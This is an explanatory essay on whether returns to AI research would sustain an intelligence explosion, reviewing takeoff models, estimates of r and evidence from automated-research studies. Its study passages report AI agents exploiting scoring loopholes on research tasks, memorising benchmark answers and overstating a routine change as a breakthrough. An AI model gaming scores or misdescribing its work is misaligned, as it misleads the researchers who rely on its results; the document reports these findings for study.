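The speed-up is uncertain. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. The newsletter thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could fit a steady trend with one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

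In Epoch AI's table of public models, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from early 2024 to September 2025, and by 22.4 points a year from then until June 2026. But Anthropic began the second period 3 points behind GPT-5 and ended it in the lead, so some of the later gain was catching up.

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would slow progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that METR changed its view of the possible obstacles several times and has little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. The same details would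 show how much of the speed-up came from extra effort and how much from better returns.

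## What takeoff models assume about returns over time

A takeoff model estimates how quickly AI would improve once AI systems do most or all of the research. Its starting value for r usually comes from records such as those for image classifiers and language models. The modeller must then assume whether and how r changes as AI progresses far beyond those records.

### Constant returns and a distant limit

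The simplest choice is to keep r fixed, as Epoch AI does in GATE. The default is 1.25, and a new paradigm can change returns only if the user enters a different number.

Eth and Davidson also use a constant r in their worked examples, but they don't expect it to stay constant. There is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, and r must be 0 at that limit because further research brings nothing. They don't say how fast r would fall on the way there. The sooner AI systems take over research, the more room for improvement remains, and the more likely r is to be above 1 at that point.

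Their best guess for r today is 1 to 4. They lower it to 0.5 to 2 for a period when the number of chips is fixed, partly because researchers have so far been able to pick the easy ideas at each new scale of computing power.

They discuss a new paradigm only in words. If chips for experiments became scarce, the field might leave machine learning for a method that needs fewer experiments, perhaps one in which researchers design systems by hand. To estimate roughly how fast such a field might improve, they look at computer algorithms in general. In one survey covering several decades, close to half of the classes of algorithm hardly improved on large problems, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and about a quarter doubled more than once a year. A new paradigm picked at random from that survey would probably improve more slowly than language models have, but researchers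 would be unlikely to adopt one that they couldn't improve.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model is broader because it includes hardware research, rising spending on chips and the years in which AI does only part of the work. Returns to hardware research have been much higher than those to software research. Davidson estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though Eth and Davidson think these figures may be somewhat too high. Including hardware therefore makes the modelled feedback loop stronger, but also slower because the chips have to be manufactured.

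### Returns that fall to zero

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives r a definite path. The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed from then on. Research effort combines AI labour, which is proportional to A, with a constant amount of computing power for experiments, so the Jones law becomes

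(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant × A^(λα − β)

Here α is the weight on labour, with a median value of 0.5. The median values of λ and β are 0.6 and 0.25, so r is 2.4. But half of the research input is computing power that doesn't grow, which raises the threshold for acceleration to 2, as in Whitfill and Wu's intermediate case. Forethought accounts for this by using λα/β, referred to below as the labour return, which is 1.2 and has a threshold of 1.

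Forethought reached 1.2 through a chain of adjustments:

| Adjustment | Labour return |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns fall further before full automation, by 2030 | 1.2 |

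The step from 4 to 3 looks too small. If α is 0.5 and computing power for experiments grew as fast as the number of researchers, computing power accounts for half of past progress, and 4 should fall to 2. The later steps would then give about 1.1 and 0.8, which is below the threshold. Forethought defends the smaller step by arguing that useful experiments have to get larger as frontier training runs do, so companies can't run many more of them than before. The median forecast therefore depends on whether that is true, which nobody outside the laboratories knows.

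The next step multiplies 3 by 9/16 to get about 1.7. The factor 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how quickly image classifiers became more efficient. It is a crude correction because the estimates differ in method as well as in how they treat scale.

After automation, each doubling of software lowers the labour return by the same amount until the return reaches 0 at a ceiling. Burtsev's finite runway implies a decline of the same shape. Forethought puts the ceiling 6 to 16 powers of ten above the first fully automated systems. Part of that gap comes from comparing an assumed 10²⁸ operations for training the AI system with the 10²⁴ that a human brain may perform in a lifetime of learning. The rest comes from possible improvements on human learning, such as more data and data that a good teacher has organised. Davidson and Houlden say this second part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

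### How much the decline matters

Forethought's rule for the time each doubling takes is

next doubling time = 2^(p(1/ρ − 1)) × current doubling time

where ρ is the labour return and p = λα = 0.3. Software has recently doubled every 3 months, by Forethought's reckoning, and full automation makes it 8 times faster in the median case, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Software supplies half of overall progress, so a year of progress at the recent pace is worth eight software doublings. The median ceiling is 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings.

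The next table shows the rule's results for these median values, with and without the decline. The last column shows what would happen if software kept improving at 8 times its old pace.

| Months after automation | Years of progress, ρ constant at 1.2 | Years of progress, ρ falling | Years of progress, steady pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
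| 12 | infinite after 11 months | 4.4 | 4.0 |

If the return falls, ρ drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. The pace peaks before the fifth month at about 11 times the old one and falls to about 5 times by the end of the year. Nearly all of the 4.4 years comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop adds less than half a year. Someone who knew only that the median return is above 1 would expect a very different result.

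How returns decline matters as much as whether they do. Forethought says that returns might instead stay steady until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. In that case, the median values would give ten years of progress in a little over ten months. Returns might also fall sooner, for example if later improvements need enormous experiments.

Forethought draws its starting values at random, with ρ between 0.4 and 3.6, and follows a fixed path for each draw. About 60% of the simulations fit at least three years of progress into one year, and about 20% fit at least ten. A variant that models the gradual approach to full automation starts earlier, with a median ρ of 1.7 and a ceiling 14 years away. This variant raises the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one from 17% to 32%.

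### If returns change in month six

Forethought's model leaves out the possibilities that AI systems discover a radically new paradigm and that the current one stops yielding progress soon after automation. Davidson and Houlden expect these omissions to make the model understate the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

The table shows how much such a change could matter if it came 20 doublings into the median run, a little over six months in. By then the labour return has fallen to 0.93. The rows give the results at the end of the year for different changes. In all but the first two rows, the new method also moves the ceiling back to 88 doublings away. As before, ρ then falls steadily towards 0.

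| Change after 20 doublings | Years of progress in 12 months |
|---|---|
| ρ drops to 0.6 | 3.7 |
| No change | 4.4 |
| ρ returns to 1.2 | 5.6 |
| ρ returns to 1.2 and the pace triples at once | 8.3 |
| ρ rises to 2.4 | 12.7 |

A drop in returns reduces progress by less than a year because the run was already slowing. The gains from a new paradigm are larger and depend on its type. Restoring ρ to its starting value adds about a year, because a doubling took almost as long after the change as before it. A reset that also triples the pace adds nearly four years. The last row is the only one in which returns end up better than on the day of automation, and progress in that row covers most of the distance to the new ceiling before the year is over.

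The table uses an assumed date for the change. As in the invented history where paradigms arrive on fixed dates, the forecast would also depend on whether faster research brings that date forward.

### Forecasts without a single r

The research supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, relies less on r. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland mainly estimated how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without help from AI systems, and how much AI would speed them up. They estimated a 5-fold speed-up from an AI system that matches the best human programmers and a 417-fold speed-up from one that surpasses the best human researchers. At 417-fold, ten years of human work would take about nine days.

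A forecast of this kind accounts for diminishing returns and new paradigms implicitly, in its estimate of human working time. If people would need to discover a new method first, a good estimate already includes the time that would take. This avoids the question of whether r is constant, but past data, which constrain r a little, hardly constrain this estimate at all. Forethought estimates about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the supplement's median scenario.

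Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) use many returns instead of one, and Cunningham and colleagues adapt their method. Each input that builds up over time, such as software, training chips or data, gets a row and a column in a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which output of one input rises when the stock of another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of feedback among the inputs, is above 1.

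Suppose software and chips are the only two inputs. A 1% rise in software raises the output of new software by 0.9% and of new chips by 0.3%. A 1% rise in chips raises the output of new software by 0.3% and of new chips by 0.6%. Neither input could sustain acceleration alone, but together they can, because the matrix of these four numbers has a largest eigenvalue of 1.09, which is above 1. So an r below 1 for software doesn't rule out acceleration once AI also pays for more chips. A new paradigm would change these numbers, but the theory doesn't predict when or by how much.

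### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues allow the exponents in the Jones law to change over time. Their condition for acceleration depends on the returns at a given moment, so it could hold today but not next year. They think AI will very likely help with some parts of model training more than others, producing temporary growth spurts.

Suppose training requires two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI research improves only the second. Making the second step 10 times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient makes training 1.98 times as efficient, and the overall gain can never reach 2, however efficient the second step becomes. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second step raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after the hundredfold gain, another 1% improvement raises it by only 0.01%.

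Anyone measuring r during such a spurt would see high returns and then a collapse, as if the field had run out of ideas. But the first step might still have plenty of room for improvement. If AI systems then learned to improve it too, progress would pick up again, and the record would look the same as if a new paradigm had arrived.

Some parts of training also have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can improve at most twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where checking takes many, as in designing new architectures.

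An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might get better and better at optimising training but improve slowly at the tasks that matter to the wider economy, for instance because those tasks need data that nobody has collected. In that case, r measured on efficiency would be a poor guide to progress on those tasks.

### The calibration

For their numerical estimate, Cunningham and colleagues hold one term fixed after all. The condition behind their 15% requirement for each ECI point is

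r × h × k > 1

where h is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and k is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). Epoch AI's data on training computation give a k of about 6.5, if better algorithms and more computing power have the same effect. With r = 1, h must be above 1/6.5, which is the 15%. One more point then raises research effort by 15%, which eventually raises efficiency by about 15%, which adds about one more point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

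The value r = 1 is a ratio estimate, so it depends on steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect growth to stay steady if AI systems start to speed up research, and they leave measuring r without steady growth to future work. There are already signs that growth is not steady. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that use made up 5% of research spending and kept growing at that rate, total research effort would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. With efficiency still tripling each year, r would be 0.73 and the requirement would be 21%. Cunningham and colleagues keep the older threefold figure partly because the estimate of efficiency growth also dates from 2024.

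The observed value of 9% per point comes from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The calculation assumes that AI gave engineers no speed-up at the beginning and a fourfold speed-up at the end, and (ln 4)/16 is 0.087. The engineers estimated the fourfold speed-up themselves, and for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, which would give only 2% to 4% per point.

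But 9% is an average over a period in which h was probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If h rose in a straight line from 0 and averaged 9%, it would now be about 17%, above the threshold. However, research also needs chips, so a fourfold speed-up in engineering raises research effort less than fourfold. If labour accounts for a third of the input, the current value would be only about 6%. In a note for METR, two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

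Cunningham and colleagues find that h, the help that AI gives to research, is rising. Fishing out is a separate effect that lowers r through β, so r can fall while h rises. If h rose to 20% while r stayed at 1, the product would be 1.3 and progress would accelerate by itself. If r fell to 0.7 over the same period because the easy ideas had run out, the product would be 0.91 and progress would not accelerate by itself.

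## Carrying human-era estimates into automated research

Most of these models take their starting value of r from years when people did nearly all the research and laboratories bought more chips every year. Neither condition would hold in an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Some researchers therefore expect lower returns than the historical data suggest, others expect higher returns, and a few think the data come from the wrong technology.

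### New paradigms without new chips

The argument for lower returns is that new paradigms may depend on growing computing power. AlexNet needed cheap graphics processors, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of training runs, and reasoning models needed longer answers and far more reinforcement learning. If they do, a fixed stock of chips would prevent new paradigms as well as the small gains from adapting methods to each new scale. In the hypothetical field with a ratio estimate of 1.4, r would fall to 0.8, its value within a paradigm.

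Greenblatt and Mallen faced a version of this objection when they argued on a forum that AI could become extremely capable without first expanding chip production. A reader replied that chips, spending and algorithms had always grown together, and saw no reason why algorithms would start to outpace the other two.

Greenblatt answered with rough figures. Algorithms improve 3-fold to 4-fold a year, hardware grows 4-fold, and labour grows 1.6-fold after allowing for duplication and weaker new hires. He guesses that researchers with a tenth of the chips would work 2.5 times slower, which gives chips a weight of log₁₀ 2.5 = 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6. The growth rate of research input is then

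0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln 1.6 = 0.55 + 0.28 = 0.84 a year (after rounding)

Chips supplied two thirds of that growth. Under the Jones law with steady growth, the return to labour alone is 0.6 × ln 3/0.84 = 0.79 if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, and 0.99 if they improve 4-fold. Greenblatt also guesses that doubling efficiency slightly more than doubles the labour that the chips can supply, which raises the range to 0.87–1.09. He thinks his numbers somewhat favour self-sustaining acceleration, but gives it only about a 50% chance of being feasible.

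This calculation already holds chips for experiments fixed, but it leaves out the argument about paradigms. The 2.5-fold guess covers only how much slower today's researchers would work with fewer chips. Researchers with fewer chips might also not have adopted the transformer, in which case the weight on chips should be above 0.4 and the range falls below 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses companies' purchases to estimate how well labour can replace chips. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When wages rose 1% relative to chip prices, companies raised their ratio of research chips to staff by 2.58%, which suggests that abundant AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips. When they instead counted experiments near the size of a frontier training run, the figure was −0.10, or effectively zero,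 so extra labour would add nothing without extra experiments. But they had no yearly data on research computing power and assumed that it was always a third of training computing power. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

They also mention in passing that algorithms may lose value as training runs grow, because a method that suits GPT-2 may not suit GPT-4. A constant loss doesn't affect the ratio estimate, since steady growth still requires λ g_I = β g_A. But if a laboratory had fixed chips and its training runs stopped growing, the loss would stop too, and efficiency would immediately grow faster by that amount.

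Not every paradigm has needed more hardware. Stockfish's neural network ran on the same ordinary processors as the code it replaced. But chess is a small field, and the three large shifts in deep learning all fit the argument for lower returns. Three cases are too few to tell whether growing computing power led researchers to find new methods or only made the methods become useful sooner.

### Far outside the observed range

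Even with the right r, the Jones law may fail at the speeds that automation implies. Economists fitted it to inputs growing by a few percent a year, while AI research effort has grown perhaps threefold a year. Automation could quickly raise effort by several orders of magnitude, and the law includes no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With λ = 0.5, a millionfold rise in effort makes progress a thousand times faster, so a year of progress would take about nine hours. Many experiments take longer than that, and some can start only after others have finished.

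The law also treats a better researcher as a larger number of ordinary ones, and Forethought's model makes this conversion explicit. If a researcher one standard deviation above average is worth three average researchers, and three times as many researchers make progress 1.5 times as fast, the model assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the pace by another 1.5. Researchers five standard deviations above average would then make progress 7.6 times as fast, as if each were 243 average researchers. Nobody has evidence that this holds beyond the range of human ability.

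### Ideas that people missed

Human researchers have tried the ideas that look easy to people. An AI system that had read nearly everything ever published might find other ideas easy, such as those that combine results from distant fields. Past diminishing returns would then reflect how quickly people used up the ideas they could see, and the AI system would start with ideas they had not tried.

A single new pool of ideas would be a reset and would not change r. For a lasting effect, each generation of AI systems would have to find ideas that the previous one missed. New pools would then open as efficiency rose, and the field could accelerate even if r were below 1 within each pool.

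Greenblatt and Mallen similarly argue that one large algorithmic advance could start a period of fast progress because its easy improvements would still be available. They cite the arrival of o1 and o3 as a precedent. Part of that speed-up may have come from moving computing power into a nearly unused stage of training, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could repeat this only if the next method also started out using little computing power.

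Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by Google DeepMind researchers, give a reason to expect the opposite. Today's models learn mainly from human writing and may be unable to form concepts that people don't already have. The researchers call this limit the abstraction barrier and present it as a hypothesis. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's, but only on science from before Newton. Such a model seems unlikely to reach general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

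The barrier would probably matter less for software than for physics. In the NanoGPT speedrun, most of the gains came from ideas that entrants imported or adapted. Combining existing concepts could therefore sustain progress in a field for a long time, though it might not produce the next paradigm.

*From AGI to ASI* lists paradigm shifts as one of four routes from human-level AI to AI that outperforms large organisations. The others are more computing power, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves itself. Genewein and colleagues distinguish shifts, such as completely new architectures, from evolutions of the current paradigm, such as longer memory or learning after deployment. They expect shifts mainly when evolutions reach a ceiling, much as Olsson did for technology in general. They consider the effects of shifts nearly impossible to predict, so their account supports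 widening the range for r but not moving its centre.

They are more optimistic that automated research can keep up as research gets harder. Sustaining Moore's law came to require 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But by their estimate, effective computing power grows tenfold a year, so a laboratory could run 18 times as many automated researchers after little more than a year.

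However, the tenfold figure combines better chips (1.5-fold), more spending (2.5-fold) and better algorithms (3-fold). With a fixed stock of chips, only the algorithms improve, and an 18-fold rise takes 2.6 years. If AI research effort has had to triple every year to keep efficiency growing steadily, it would also have to rise 18-fold over those 2.6 years. The supply of researchers would then grow exactly as fast as required, which is the r = 1 case again.

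### A different technology

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks these estimates may concern the wrong technology. His *Foom & Doom 1* revisits an older scenario, associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes expects such a system to come from a paradigm other than language models, and he expects that paradigm to need little research to go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing people. In that case, r for language models would be as uninformative as r for hand-built image features was in 2011.

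One of his reasons is that humans are far better than chimpanzees at rocketry, biology and quantum mechanics, although evolution had too little time to add many complicated algorithms after the two lineages split. A fairly simple method might therefore be enough for all of these abilities. This is some evidence that the method is short, but much weaker evidence that people could find it with little research, since evolution's search used different resources from ours.

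A common reply is that somebody would already have found such a profitable paradigm. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields with a lot of money at stake, but gives a few examples of simple ideas that people overlooked for years, such as wheels on suitcases. Other critics reply that the usual reasons to expect gradual progress apply to any paradigm, because a weak early version would be worth money, so people would invest in it and improve it before it became dangerous.

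Image recognition partly supports both sides. Convolutional networks had little effect on most of the field for more than twenty years, and an observer in 2011 could not have predicted their success from the returns to hand-built features. But the rapid gains after 2012 also came with many more teams and much larger training runs, and success on one test is much narrower than general ability.

Language models also matter for Byrnes's forecast if they help find their successor. Returns within the current paradigm would then affect when the new one arrives, even if they couldn't be used to predict how fast it would advance afterwards.

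### The apple-picking model

All these arguments treat AI researchers as good enough to replace people. Current agents contribute to research without replacing anyone, and Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe that situation. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the lowest share h. Let x be spending on people and y spending on agents, with p and q the rates at which a unit of each finds unpicked apples. (These letters replace their own, which clash with symbols used above.) The share of apples left is

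h e^(−px − qy) + (1 − h) e^(−px)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose h = 0.6, p = 0.1 and q = 1, so agents find apples ten times as fast per dollar. The best plan is to spend on agents first and switch to people when another dollar brings the same gain from either. This happens after 2.6 units of spending on agents, when 44% of the apples are left. People working alone would have needed 8.1 units to get that far. Another 2.6 units on agents would replace only one more unit of human work. Cunningham and Shetty describe this as one agent matching one person while two agents don't match two people.

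Defining efficiency as A = [ln(1/share left)]^(1/β) connects the model to the Jones law. With β = 1, a human-only record gives r = 1 at every stage. The local return to agents, starting from an unpicked tree, is very different.

| Units spent | Local return to people | Local return to agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 |

So the same field can have a constant r for people and a collapsing one for agents. If agents beat years of human work in their first week and then stall, it would be wrong to extrapolate the early pace or to conclude from the stall that the field is exhausted. After the agents stall, people continue to remove the same percentage of what is left per dollar as before.

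A stronger model has a larger h and starts a new burst. Progress sustains itself without people if a 1-point rise in h brings enough new improvements within reach to raise the next generation's h by more than 1 point. Whether it does depends on how many improvements lie just above the agents' current h, which we can't infer from a human-era r because people found improvements at every height. Cunningham and Shetty say that aggregate progress may look smooth anyway, since companies release models often and people also use AI in their own work.

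From a very loose reading of the evidence, the paper estimates in one place that an agent's work on an already optimised problem was worth about a week of professional labour as of March 2026, and in another that it was worth around a month. The basic version of its model assumes that people can find every idea up to the limit of human ability, so it excludes ideas that only AI systems would notice.

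### New methods or better tuning?

Early successes of automated research mostly look like easy improvements. In March 2026, Karpathy let an agent work on the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. He said the gains were real but not yet groundbreaking research. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that evolves computer programs, sped up an important piece of training code by 23%, but according to Whitfill and Wu this shortened training by only 1%.

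The largest direct test of novelty is *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), in which Li, Yang and colleagues gave seven models 36 tasks in AI research and engineering. Each task came with a working but deliberately weak program to improve, an automatic score and a limit of 2 to 12 hours. The models tried each task three times, and the researchers examined each model's best attempt at each task, 252 in all. Of these, 111 combined known techniques, 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring, and only 3 used a new approach. None of the three came from the two highest-scoring models. One of them recast predicting video frames as tracking motion, using familiar components.

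This is good evidence that invention was rare, but the exact share means little. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions, and people checked only those it had marked as new, so they would have missed any new solution it had misclassified. There was also no human comparison, and experts with twelve hours and a score to raise might combine known techniques too. The tests ended in July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

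Other 2026 studies point to how the agents get stuck:

- *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that Claude Code repeatedly presented a standard way of lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough. Agents that found a helpful change in the first hour often spent the rest of the run tuning around it.
- In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), one agent designed image-recognition networks over a long period. The study attributes most of the agent's bias to the rule for judging results, and the rest to caution after bold failures and attachment to papers it already knew.
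- *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had an agent choose its own questions and write five papers. AI reviewers rated them below the standard of a main conference and gave low marks for novelty, though nobody calibrated those reviews against human decisions.

Some of this comes from the set-up and could change without a better model. Li and colleagues added an instruction to reconsider the approach after every five saved changes. On one task, the agent then stopped refining its Python code and rewrote it in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. In the apple-picking model, this is like making the robot taller by changing only its prompt. But the revised set-up brought no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

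The strongest counterevidence comes from mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list AI-produced work that includes a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. This work is hard to describe as tuning. But confirming a proof doesn't require a training run, so success in mathematics doesn't show what agents could do with a fixed stock of chips.

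### Observations that would separate the positions

Aggregate progress won't distinguish these positions while chips, staff and AI use all grow together. The table gives more specific observations for each.

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| New paradigms need growing computing power | Teams whose chips stay fixed find fewer new methods, even with far more AI labour | Such teams find new methods as often as before |
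| AI systems notice what people missed | Each new model improves heavily optimised code with methods that experts consider new | Gains remain combinations of known techniques |
| Agents pick the low apples | A second run of the same agent adds little, and a better model restarts progress | A second run adds as much as the first |
| Another paradigm makes the estimates irrelevant | A method with few staff and chips goes from toy problems to broad superiority in a year or two | Rivals improve gradually, or laboratories absorb them into language models |

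Researchers could test the first position now by randomly assigning different computing budgets to similar teams, though only large laboratories could check whether the resulting methods work at frontier scale. They could test the abstraction barrier by training a model only on text from before 2017 and seeing whether it proposes anything like the transformer. The cutoff would have to be strict, because models can memorise the answer, as some did in METR's speedrun trials.
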